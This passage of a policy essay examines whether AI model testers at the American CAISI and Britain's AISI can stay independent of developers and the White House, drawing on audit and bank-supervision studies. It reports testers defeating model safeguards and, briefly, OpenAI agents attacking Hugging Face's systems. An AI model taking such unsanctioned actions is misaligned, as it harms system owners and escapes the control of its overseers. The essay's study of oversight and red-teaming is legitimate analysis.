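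The bias was smaller across all pollutants but still large. Back-checks showed that about 44 of every 100 readings at plants under the usual system were over the limit. Auditors reported only about 15, so roughly two-thirds of the violations went unreported. Under the new system, auditors missed about 5 of 39 violations, or one in seven.

| Per 100 readings, all pollutants | Usual system | New system |
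|---|---|---|
| Over the limit, according to back-checks | 44.3 | 38.5 |
| Over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5 | 33.1 |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8 | 5.4 |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. The new system therefore did not simply attract more honest firms, and these firms could evidently measure pollution accurately when they had a reason to. This counts against the view, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to Max Bazerman and others, that auditors deeply involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. But random assignment also gave plants auditors they had not chosen and might not have known, so weaker personal ties could explain some of the improvement.

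The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers think each change depended on the others. Without back-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the readings, and without random assignment, a plant could keep looking for a lenient auditor. The usual system already limited plants to three years with the same firm, so rotation alone was not enough when plants could choose the next auditor.

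About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily have been chance.

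The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was below 1.5 times the limit.

Gujarat's audit market was an extreme case, with many small firms selling reports for less than the cost of the work. Duflo and colleagues point out that auditors in a more concentrated market may have a reputation to protect, though they doubt that reputation is enough without regulation. They also warn that the improvement might fade if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. Inventing a dust reading for a fee is also much cruder than the deference a legislator might show an intelligence chief. The experiment is strong evidence about inspectors who depend on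 the inspected for pay, but it did not test what happens when they depend on them for access.

### Whether secrecy makes information look better

Overseers might also be lenient because they overvalue what they are shown. Ellsberg described an extreme version, in which people with access to secrets stop listening to anyone without that access. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (*The Secrecy Heuristic*, 2014) tested a milder version in three experiments on American foreign policy. In the first, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave secret information more weight than public information.

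The second experiment used two real government papers from 1995, one by the State Department and one by the National Security Council. They took opposite sides on whether the United States should try to stop a sale of fighter jets between other countries. The researchers told participants that one paper had been classified and the other had always been public, and decided at random which was which. Most people thought the "classified" paper was more accurate and better reasoned, whichever it was, according to the researchers' own account in The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*

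In the third experiment, everyone read the same 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Those who believed it had been secret gave higher ratings to both the memo and the decisions officials had based on it.

The effect was modest. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) gives average quality ratings of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information on a scale from 1 to 11, a difference of about 5 per cent of the scale's range. Richey does not report how widely the ratings varied, which is needed to compare the effect with those in other studies.

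The participants were judging old documents and had no agency to please, so the experiments do not show that secrecy makes overseers lenient. A secret document that embarrassed an agency would presumably have seemed more convincing too. But most of the secrets overseers see come from the body they oversee, so overrating them will usually favour that body's account. The third experiment may matter more for the public, who may put extra trust in a reassuring statement from a committee or a testing institute because it rests on evidence they cannot see.

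### Examiners inside banks

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a regional branch of the American central bank, supervises some of the country's largest banks and has placed examiners in their offices. Examiners must keep what they learn confidential. The banks must by law show examiners their books, and they neither choose the examiners nor pay their salaries, so the examiners largely lack the incentive that corrupted Gujarat's auditors.

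In 2009, after the financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked the finance professor David Beim to study what had gone wrong (Beim 2014, testimony to the Senate banking committee). Beim reported that a number of people believed supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and so had been less forceful in finding problems and following them up. One supervisor described his own experience as "regulatory capture" (Common Dreams' *Inside the New York Fed* (2014)).

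The report suggested that examiners deferred to bankers partly because they relied on good relationships with them to do their work, and often believed that "a non-confrontational style will enhance that process", according to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. This is a mild form of dependence for access, since an examiner can demand a document but may need a banker's help to know which one to ask for.

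The report also gave reasons that had little to do with dependence on the banks. Some interviewees blamed a lack of seniority and training. Examiners also found it demoralising when a bank complained about them and their managers seemed not to support them (CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014)). Such an examiner might go easy on a bank mainly to avoid trouble with their managers.

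Interviews held just after a crisis are likely to make earlier supervision look worse than it seemed at the time, and Beim had no comparison group. But the New York Fed commissioned the study and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own failings.

Beim suggested hiring expert examiners who would speak up and contradict their superiors. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in compliance, seemed to be such a person. The New York Fed placed her inside the investment bank Goldman Sachs in late 2011 and dismissed her after seven months (ProPublica's *Carmen Segarra's Secret Recordings from Inside New York Fed*). During that time she secretly recorded about 46 hours of audio (ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes*).

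One recording concerned a deal whose terms appeared to require Goldman to get a "no objection" from the New York Fed. Segarra's colleague Michael Silva raised the clause gently, and only once, when examiners met the bank. Goldman replied that the clause did not mean what it appeared to (WILL's *Former Fed Bank Examiner Says Secret Tapes Show Fed Leniency*).

In another recording, of a 40-minute meeting a week before Segarra's dismissal, her boss repeatedly pressed her to change her conclusion that Goldman lacked a policy on conflicts of interest. She offered to go through her evidence with senior officials and to accept being overruled once she had submitted her findings, but this did not satisfy him, according to Boing Boing (2014).

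The New York Fed said it had dismissed her "based entirely on performance grounds" (PBS's *Ray Rice video last week, today ear-opening audio inside Fed*). Some colleagues had complained that she was abrasive. She sued, and a judge threw out the case without deciding whether her account was right.

The recordings cover one examiner's time at one bank, and she chose when to record. Her boss may honestly have thought she was wrong. But he could have let her submit the finding and then overruled it, which would have left a record of the disagreement. Bank supervision is confidential, so the public heard about this only because she had secretly taped her colleagues.

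### Future jobs and changes of examiner

Inspectors on a public salary may still hope for a better-paid job with the company they inspect. Research on how much this matters is mixed. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied credit analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. Before leaving, they gave their future employers higher ratings than a rival agency did, but they did not inflate their ratings of other companies.

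Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. If banks mainly rewarded leniency, one would expect fewer to leave at those times. Banks may instead have been hiring people who understood the rules, which would give an ambitious regulator a reason to be strict.

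Changing the examiner can reveal leniency even if it does not eliminate it. Many American banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners lowered the same banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks tended to fail more often where state regulators were more lenient. The paper found no sign that the prospect of future jobs explained the difference. It seemed to arise because state regulators gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, because they had fewer resources.

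### What carries over to model testers

Civil servants at the American and British testing institutes do not lose a fee when they write a harsh report, so the clearest lesson from Gujarat applies more to private testers whom developers pay. But both institutes need a developer's consent to test its next model, and none of these studies measured how needing consent changes a report. The New York Fed's experience suggests that needing cooperation can influence even inspectors with legal powers, and METR has described how its relationships with developers affected its judgment.

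Voluntary access also lets a developer avoid testing. In Gujarat, about 30 per cent of the plants in the study filed no audit in a given year, although the regulator could close them for it. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the usual audit system, especially dirty plants were among those that did not file. An AI developer that expects a bad result likewise has the most reason to decline testing, and it faces no such penalty.

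Governments have already copied central payment by funding their own testers. But the fee in Gujarat also had to cover the cost of the work, and it was nearly double what plants normally paid. An institute without enough staff or computing power may skip measurements even if nobody presses it to be lenient.

Random assignment is harder to copy. An institute could choose the staff for each test by lot, and proposals for AI assessors include rotation and cooling-off periods. These measures might keep testers from growing too close to one company. But random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because a plant could not reject its auditor, and a developer can still refuse to let the institute test its models at all. Changing that would take a law or a binding contract.

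**Back-checks**, in which a second team repeats a random share of the first team's tests, look more promising, since a saved copy of a model does not change between visits as a factory's emissions do. But the developer would have to admit the second team as well. Disagreements would also be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where both sides measured the same pollutants in the same way against a legal limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that frontier AI lacks a stable scientific consensus, and most existing standards for managing AI risk were written before frontier AI existed. Two honest teams could therefore reach different conclusions about whether a model is dangerous.

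Outside researchers could repeat some tests after a model's release without special access. This would discourage testers from making claims that anyone could later disprove. But the public version has its safeguards switched on and may differ from the one the institute tested, so these checks would miss much of what matters.

**Pay for accuracy** is the least suitable of the four changes, because it needs a reliable measure of the truth. A related idea that might work better is to change something at random and see whether the inspector reports it, a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) that Duflo and colleagues cite. A third party could train a hidden dangerous ability into a model and pass it to testers among ordinary models. If they missed it, they would learn that their methods were inadequate. Testing whether they would also report bad news about a developer would require that developer's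 help, because the testers would have to believe that the developer meant to release the model.

Even if all this made the reports more accurate, developers might not change their plans. Gujarat's dirtiest plants polluted less when accurate readings reached a regulator that could cut off their electricity, but a voluntary testing agreement gives a government institute no comparable power.

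## The US testing centre: voluntary agreements, then a classified framework

No federal law requires an American developer to let the government test a model before release. The testing centre, CAISI, has therefore relied on voluntary agreements since August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with it. Such a memorandum usually records what the parties intend to do and gives neither side much to enforce in court.

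### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* outlines the terms. The institute would have access to each company's major new models before and after their release. It would work with the companies on measuring and reducing risks, and planned to suggest safety improvements in close collaboration with its British counterpart. The announcement does not cover how long testers would have, whether the companies would switch off safeguards, or who could publish results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements neither provided for public transparency about the tests nor included every frontier developer.

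NIST had linked the memoranda to President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Donald Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, but the memoranda and the testing continued. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said it had also renegotiated the earlier ones to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

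Neither announcement included the text of an agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether the renegotiation gave testers more or less access, or whether all five companies accepted the same terms. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested a later framework of government rules on AI testing in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), but did not request these agreements.

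The Commerce Department took the May announcement off its website within a week. According to Rozen's Reuters report, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, the link led to an error page by 11 May and later redirected readers to CAISI's site. The department and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. The removal may have been routine, since NIST, which is part of the department, has the same announcement on its site. But two months later, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* still described the removal as unexplained.

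### What is public about the tests

NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. The total includes tests done after release, so it does not show how many models CAISI examined early enough to affect a launch. It is also not a count of published reports, although The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) treated it as one.

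Developers "frequently" gave models with reduced or removed safeguards to CAISI. The announcement does not name these developers or explain why others did not do so. The agreements also support testing in classified facilities, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. Specialists from across the government give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group CAISI convenes on AI and national security.

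CAISI's testers have far better access than Rockefeller had in 2003, because they are technicians and can put their own questions to the model. Transformer reported that the centre was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November 2026. Transformer put the centre's funding for the year at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year government loan. By that estimate, the British institute still had almost six times as much money, and it had more than three times as many staff.

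CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026, but the White House removed him after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that gave national security agencies the leading role in testing. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency to design a testing system within 60 days. They had to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI. The procedure has five steps:

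1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure the model's "advanced cyber capabilities" with a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests whose contents are secret.
3. The NSA's director decides whether the model is covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and other officials.
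4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who receive early access so that they can, for example, strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

There is no step at which the government approves the model, and no instruction for officials who find it dangerous. The 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, so the public launch may come later.

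The order is unclear about what the NSA director decides. The agencies must "determine the threshold" for a covered model, and the director must make "such a determination". The second phrase could mean setting the threshold, applying it to a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both. It objects that nobody outside would then have the expertise and position to catch the director's mistakes, and proposes independent assessors.

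Because the threshold is classified, a developer that knows its own model still has to ask the government whether the model is covered, and it cannot check the answer. In the intelligence cases, the overseen body knew the secrets and the overseer had to ask for them. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

A benchmark of cyber capabilities will miss other dangers. A model that is poor at breaking into computers but good at helping someone make a biological weapon would fall below a threshold based only on hacking. CAISI's own evaluations also cover biological and chemical risks. If the 30-day review replaces the centre's tests instead of adding to them, the government could check for fewer kinds of harm.

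**The nondisclosure clause** makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The agencies had to fill in the details. The order allows both a narrow version, which might forbid testers to reveal the model's weights or how the company trained it, and a broad one, which could forbid them to mention what they found or that they had tested the model.

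**The bar on mandatory licensing** provides only that nothing "in this section" authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The government keeps whatever powers it has under other laws, and it used one of them ten days later.

### The framework that companies saw and the public did not

The White House announced in early August that it had finished the framework on time. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). An unnamed official acknowledged that the document was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to an Axios report quoted in Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026).

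Some of the companies under review did see the framework. On 4 August, officials went through a draft in Washington with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Protect Democracy says Congress had not seen the rules. If so, legislators knew less about them than the Gang of Eight knew about the NSA's surveillance.

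What is known of the contents comes from people who had received briefings on White House meetings and spoke to Axios. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) summarises their account:

- The framework covers closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer, if they have advanced capabilities that could threaten national security. It does not clearly define either part of that test.
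- It leaves out open models, which anyone can download.
- During the 30-day review the model stays in a high-security environment, which keeps a log of everyone who uses it. The company's own employees have restricted access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

Leaving out open models is a serious gap, because a developer cannot recall one after release. The access rules could solve part of the problem that the Senate's investigators had with the CIA's computers. The developer will struggle to watch the tests if the government runs the secure environment, but if the developer runs it, the company would be able to see from the logs who was testing and when. The reports do not make clear who keeps the logs.

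The NSA seems to want a broader programme. Its deputy director said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

### The attempt to obtain the text

Protect Democracy filed its FOIA requests on 7 August with four agencies and offices. It asked for the framework's text, the companies involved and the legal authority for the programme. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the government had set up under the same executive order. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied ten days later that it would need more than the standard 20 days because of limited resources. The group sued on 1 September.

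The first response was 132 pages long and revealed very little (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). Protect Democracy narrowed its request in mid-September. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which came to 60 pages (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026). It refused despite an agreement between the two sides in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The framework was still secret in early November.

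The government had to provide an index of what it was withholding. The framework is a seven-page Word document, dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Officials withheld it under three exemptions in the act, for classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, and the government's internal deliberations and legal advice.

Two of these are hard to reconcile with what happened in August. An official said then that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps he was mistaken, or part of the document was classified, or officials classified it later. The White House had also gone through the document's contents with technology companies, which fits poorly with the exemption for internal deliberations, although the companies may have seen a different version.

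The index also lists a May draft of an executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority involving the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The same office produced John Yoo's opinions on NSA surveillance. The two programmes are very different, but in both the government withheld its legal reasoning from people who might have found mistakes in it.

### The order to stop publishing

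In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. The Standing reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among them, and that the halt would last until the government had implemented the new executive order. The framework was ready by August, but in November the Associated Press found that the centre was still not publishing its research. Members of Congress had been asking why since August.

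Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected within weeks. In a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, Budd (2026) said that public findings help other researchers and strengthen the field. He mentioned CAISI reports that had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI. The press release *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) highlights his request that the administration allow publication "to the extent possible".

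Budd's letter is mainly about competition with China. He did not argue that the public needs the results to judge American developers, or that the halt threatened CAISI's independence. Still, the letter shows that a senator who accepted the administration's security aims thought it had restricted publication too much.

After the halt, the public could still learn about government tests from the developers. Companies often publish a document describing a new model's abilities and risks, and some of these documents include findings by outside testers. Transformer reported that the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have missed those vulnerabilities, it may have found flaws and kept them confidential, or the companies may have left its findings out. If only developers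 publish results, they can choose which ones the public sees.

### The security case for secrecy

Officials have said little in detail publicly about why the framework is secret. Forlini could not establish whether the reason was national security or a wish to avoid outside comment. But the executive order and the nature of the tests suggest several good reasons to keep some of the material confidential.

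The order is meant to protect American technology from theft, and testers may learn a great deal about how a company built its model. Criminals might also learn from a report on a model's hacking ability which kinds of attack it could help them with, before anyone had fixed the weaknesses. Publishing the benchmark would let developers train their models on its questions, or keep the models just below the threshold. Budd accepted that foreign governments might steal American models or corrupt the data used to train them.

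The Congressional Research Service adds that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in government systems creates a target for attackers. This is a reason to guard the information closely and to collect no more than the tests need.

These arguments support secrecy about test questions, detailed results and unreleased products, but they are much weaker reasons to keep the basic procedure secret. Knowing which companies had joined, which officials review the results, or what testers may say afterwards would not enable anyone to steal a model. Wyden made a similar distinction in 2011 between the agencies' methods and their interpretation of the law.

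Publicity evidently does not deter every developer, since Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. The administration might still reply that companies would be less willing to volunteer if the terms were public, and that could be true of a company that wanted to refuse access quietly.

The case for stopping the reports on Chinese models is weaker still. Anyone can download DeepSeek's open models and test them. A public report could reveal something about American testing methods, but CAISI could leave out the sensitive parts.

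### Whether the tests changed any decision in June

On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to restrict two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and access stopped worldwide. The bureau relied on its power over exports, which it had never used for this purpose. The government later let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for "trusted partners" that the government did not name, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Most of these details come from Protect Democracy's court filings, which draw on press reports and on a separate lawsuit by the company Legion LegalTech.

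At the government's request, and without any public order, OpenAI also agreed that month to offer its forthcoming models only to partners the government had vetted. It released GPT-5.6 on 9 July after working closely with officials.

CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, according to Transformer, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision. It described a contest among people with access to the president, including chief of staff Susie Wiles, treasury secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the Monday after the White House first responded. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on reopening access.

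This account relies partly on anonymous sources and on reporting by others, and Transformer openly favours a stronger CAISI. The government has not published the evidence behind the order, so the centre's results may have alarmed someone with influence over the decision. The technical meetings may also have shaped the security improvements that Anthropic made before its models returned. But at most, CAISI supplied information that others could use or ignore. The Justice Department lawyers who studied the details of the NSA's programme could also refuse to sign off on it, which helped them force a change in 2004.

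The June orders also make it less clear that testing is voluntary. Section 3 sets no penalty for a developer that declines a review. But any company deciding whether to take part would know that the government had shut down Anthropic's models in an afternoon, and it might cooperate hoping to avoid the same treatment.

The effect could also go the other way, with developers becoming less willing to cooperate. Anthropic had an agreement with CAISI, which had apparently just tested its model, but this did not protect the company. A developer might conclude that giving testers a more capable version without safeguards would only give the government a reason to restrict it. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic might affect companies' compliance with the new order.

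### Whom testers may consult and who can warn the public

CAISI's testers can work with specialists from other agencies, and the 2024 announcement envisaged close collaboration with the British institute. It is unclear whether they may discuss a puzzling result with outside experts such as a university biologist or an independent security researcher. The agreements might allow it, forbid it or require the developer's permission. The Trade Secrets Act would in any case make it risky for a federal employee to share a company's secrets without authority.

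Outside testers also know too little about the government's work to correct it. Protect Democracy makes this point about the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. In late August OpenAI published a 37-page report on how its agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems, and METR and Redwood Research, another outside research group, published a separate analysis. Other researchers could read both and check their own methods, but they could not find out whether the government's review would detect similar behaviour because they had not seen the framework.

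The power to warn the public lies mostly with officials above the testers. If CAISI found a model unsafe and the developer intended to release it anyway, the testers could tell the company and their superiors, but they could not count on being able to publish their findings. The NSA would face at least as many restrictions if the results were classified. The commerce secretary or the White House could make an announcement, but no duty to do so appears in the executive order or in the public descriptions of the agreements and the framework.

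Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee marks the cuts in its reports with asterisks. The American arrangements do not appear to require a similar notice when officials withhold a whole evaluation. If CAISI publishes no report on a new model, readers cannot tell whether the centre tested it and found nothing, found something serious, or never had access.

In September, Trump asked leading AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will monitor them, according to ABC News. CAISI could be the natural body to do this, but findings it cannot publish would do little to reassure anyone outside the government.

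### Influence from developers and control by the White House

An overseer can lose its independence to the companies it tests, which is called capture, or to the officials it works for. The two may look alike from outside, since either could lead to a mild report or none at all, but they need different remedies. Longer waiting periods before testers can join a developer might reduce capture, but they would not stop a president from blocking a report.

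There are some reasons to worry about capture. CAISI needs the developers' consent for its next test, and it recruits from a small field in which they are the main employers. The commerce secretary made it the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, so it is expected to help companies as well as examine them. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A company might do this because it wants a friendly tester, a competent one, or a single federal office to deal with instead of many different rules. None of this shows that CAISI softened a finding to please a developer.

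The evidence of executive control is more direct. The White House removed a director after four days, and officials stopped the centre's publications. The president gave the NSA's director the central decision in the new review, and the administration withheld the framework's text. Transformer reported that the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic was part of the reason for Burns's removal. If that is right, officials asserted their own influence over the centre partly to limit Anthropic's.

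The halt on publication also looks more like government control than capture by industry. Officials who only wanted to protect American developers from embarrassment could have kept publishing the reports on Chinese models, which made American products look better. Security concerns, or a wish to control all the government's announcements about AI, would explain a general halt more easily. The motive is still uncertain, and the administration could have had several.

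The Associated Press report of November 2026 suggests that the White House has gained more control over the centre. Two former officials said the centre's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre and instead pointed to the president's new "Super Intelligence Force", which Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes as a body for coordinating federal AI policy.

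The two former officials spoke anonymously, and the report gives no example of a changed finding. But an informal arrangement is hard to supervise. With a formal one, Congress could ask who had the authority to alter the testers' reports and whether they had used it. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Developers would then benefit without having to influence the testers, because they could complain to the testers' superiors.

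Supporters of the arrangement think it might bring the centre more prominence and money. In June, CAISI had tested a model but had little say in what happened to it. Being closer to the White House could help its warnings reach people who can act on them. The NSA's role could also help, since the agency has expertise in cyberattacks that a small civilian office would struggle to match.

But the security agencies also want to use these models. The Congressional Research Service reports that three days after the executive order, Trump issued a memorandum directing the agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The NSA therefore has an interest in powerful hacking tools as well as a duty to judge how dangerous they are. It might be strict about a public release and still be glad the model exists. Independent civilian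 testers could challenge its judgment, but only if the White House let them publish or Congress gave them another way to be heard.

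## Britain's AI Security Institute: deep access without legal power

AISI needs developers' consent as much as CAISI does. No British law requires a company to share a model with it, and it cannot delay a launch, whatever its tests show. But it has far more money and staff than CAISI, and developers have given it unusually deep access. It also kept publishing in the summer of 2026 after American officials told CAISI to stop.

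### From the Bletchley summit to the first tests

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Eleven countries and the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed there to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* of May 2024. This political understanding did not settle how long before launch developers would share a model, or which version they would share.

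AISI also had to find people who could do the testing. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, recalled that the science department employed one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. Within a year AISI had more than 30 technical staff. By the March 2024 Budget it had tested one frontier model before release, but the progress report does not name the model.

Some developers were slow to cooperate. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if AISI found a risk. In April, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not shared their forthcoming models, and that Anthropic had released its latest ones without AISI testing them. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said that testing before release was a nice idea but very hard to carry out, and that the company was working on it with AISI. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive,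 objected to separate tests in every country and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

AISI was less than six months old, and the companies had little reason to delay a launch for testers with no track record. In May, AISI said it had seen "real engagement" from the companies. By the end of the year, it and the American institute had jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

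A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how loose the arrangement still was. Google made the model available to the public in March 2025, labelled "experimental", and published little about its safety for several weeks. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking promises it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Developers at the summit had promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing their models. Critics also complained that AISI had received the model only after its release.

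Google told TIME magazine that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI was among those who had checked Gemini 2.5. In that statement, Google did not say when AISI had received the model, which was what the critics wanted to know. A test after the launch can still find flaws, but by then anyone can exploit them. The commitments set no deadline for sharing a model, so Google could plausibly say it had kept them.

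### What developers share now

AISI's deepest access is to the safeguards that stop a model from answering dangerous questions. According to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI have given AISI specialists "non-public tooling and safeguard details". Testers who know how a filter decides what to block can go straight to the likely gaps, where an ordinary attacker would have to guess. They can then report what gets through and try again once the developer has made changes. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that one weakness government testers found had led it to restructure its safeguards.

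When AISI measures how well a model can hack, it can completely switch off the developer's filters against such misuse. It runs these tests in its own research environment, but the developer can still record AISI's questions if the model runs on the developer's servers.

This cooperation gives AISI two jobs that can conflict. It is supposed to inform the government about a model's risks, and it also helps developers strengthen their safeguards. If AISI has spent weeks helping to repair a safeguard, it may find it awkward to report that the safeguard is still inadequate, because it would partly be judging its own work. But it would probably know much less about the safeguard if it had not helped.

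The terms of access are mostly private. In 2025 the British government published legally non-binding memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They describe cooperation in general terms, much of it on economic growth and public services. They do not cover how long AISI gets with an unreleased model or whether the developer may read a report before publication. In December 2025 AISI also announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, according to a list of posts on its website.

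In February 2024, AISI set out its approach to evaluations. It would keep the details of its methods secret so that nobody, including developers, could game the tests. It would publish a selection of results and leave out proprietary, sensitive or national security information. Leaving out proprietary information protects developers, and how much is withheld depends on who decides what counts as proprietary, which AISI did not specify.

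### Which findings carry a model's name

If AISI deferred to developers, one would expect it to avoid embarrassing them by name. Its record is mixed:

| Date | Publication | Publisher | Names the models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First test results | AISI | No |
| November and December 2024 | Reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | AISI and the American institute | Yes |
| December 2025 | *Frontier AI Trends Report* | AISI | No |
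| 2026 | Documents accompanying new models | Developers | Yes |
| August 2026 | Report on unsanctioned actions by AI agents | AISI | Yes |

AISI's first results are the best evidence of its deference to companies. It reported that even basic techniques could defeat the safeguards of the models it tested, but it identified the models only by colours. All of them were already publicly available, so AISI had no unreleased product to protect. It may have withheld the names to keep criminals from learning which model was easiest to misuse, but that information would have helped them little if all the safeguards were weak. Customers and rival researchers could have learned a good deal from the names. AISI also badly needed companies to share their next models at the time.

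The two joint reports of late 2024 were more candid. The one on Claude said testers had usually got past the model's safeguards. But it came out about four weeks after Anthropic released the model, so no outsider could have used it to argue for a delay.

The trends report a year later drew on two years of tests and again left out the names of individual models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists strengthening transparency and improving public understanding among the report's purposes. Readers could learn that models in general were getting better at hacking or biology, but not which company had the weakest safeguards. AISI had tested the models at different times and with different levels of access, so naming them might have been unfair, but it could have explained those differences alongside the names, as testers of other products do.

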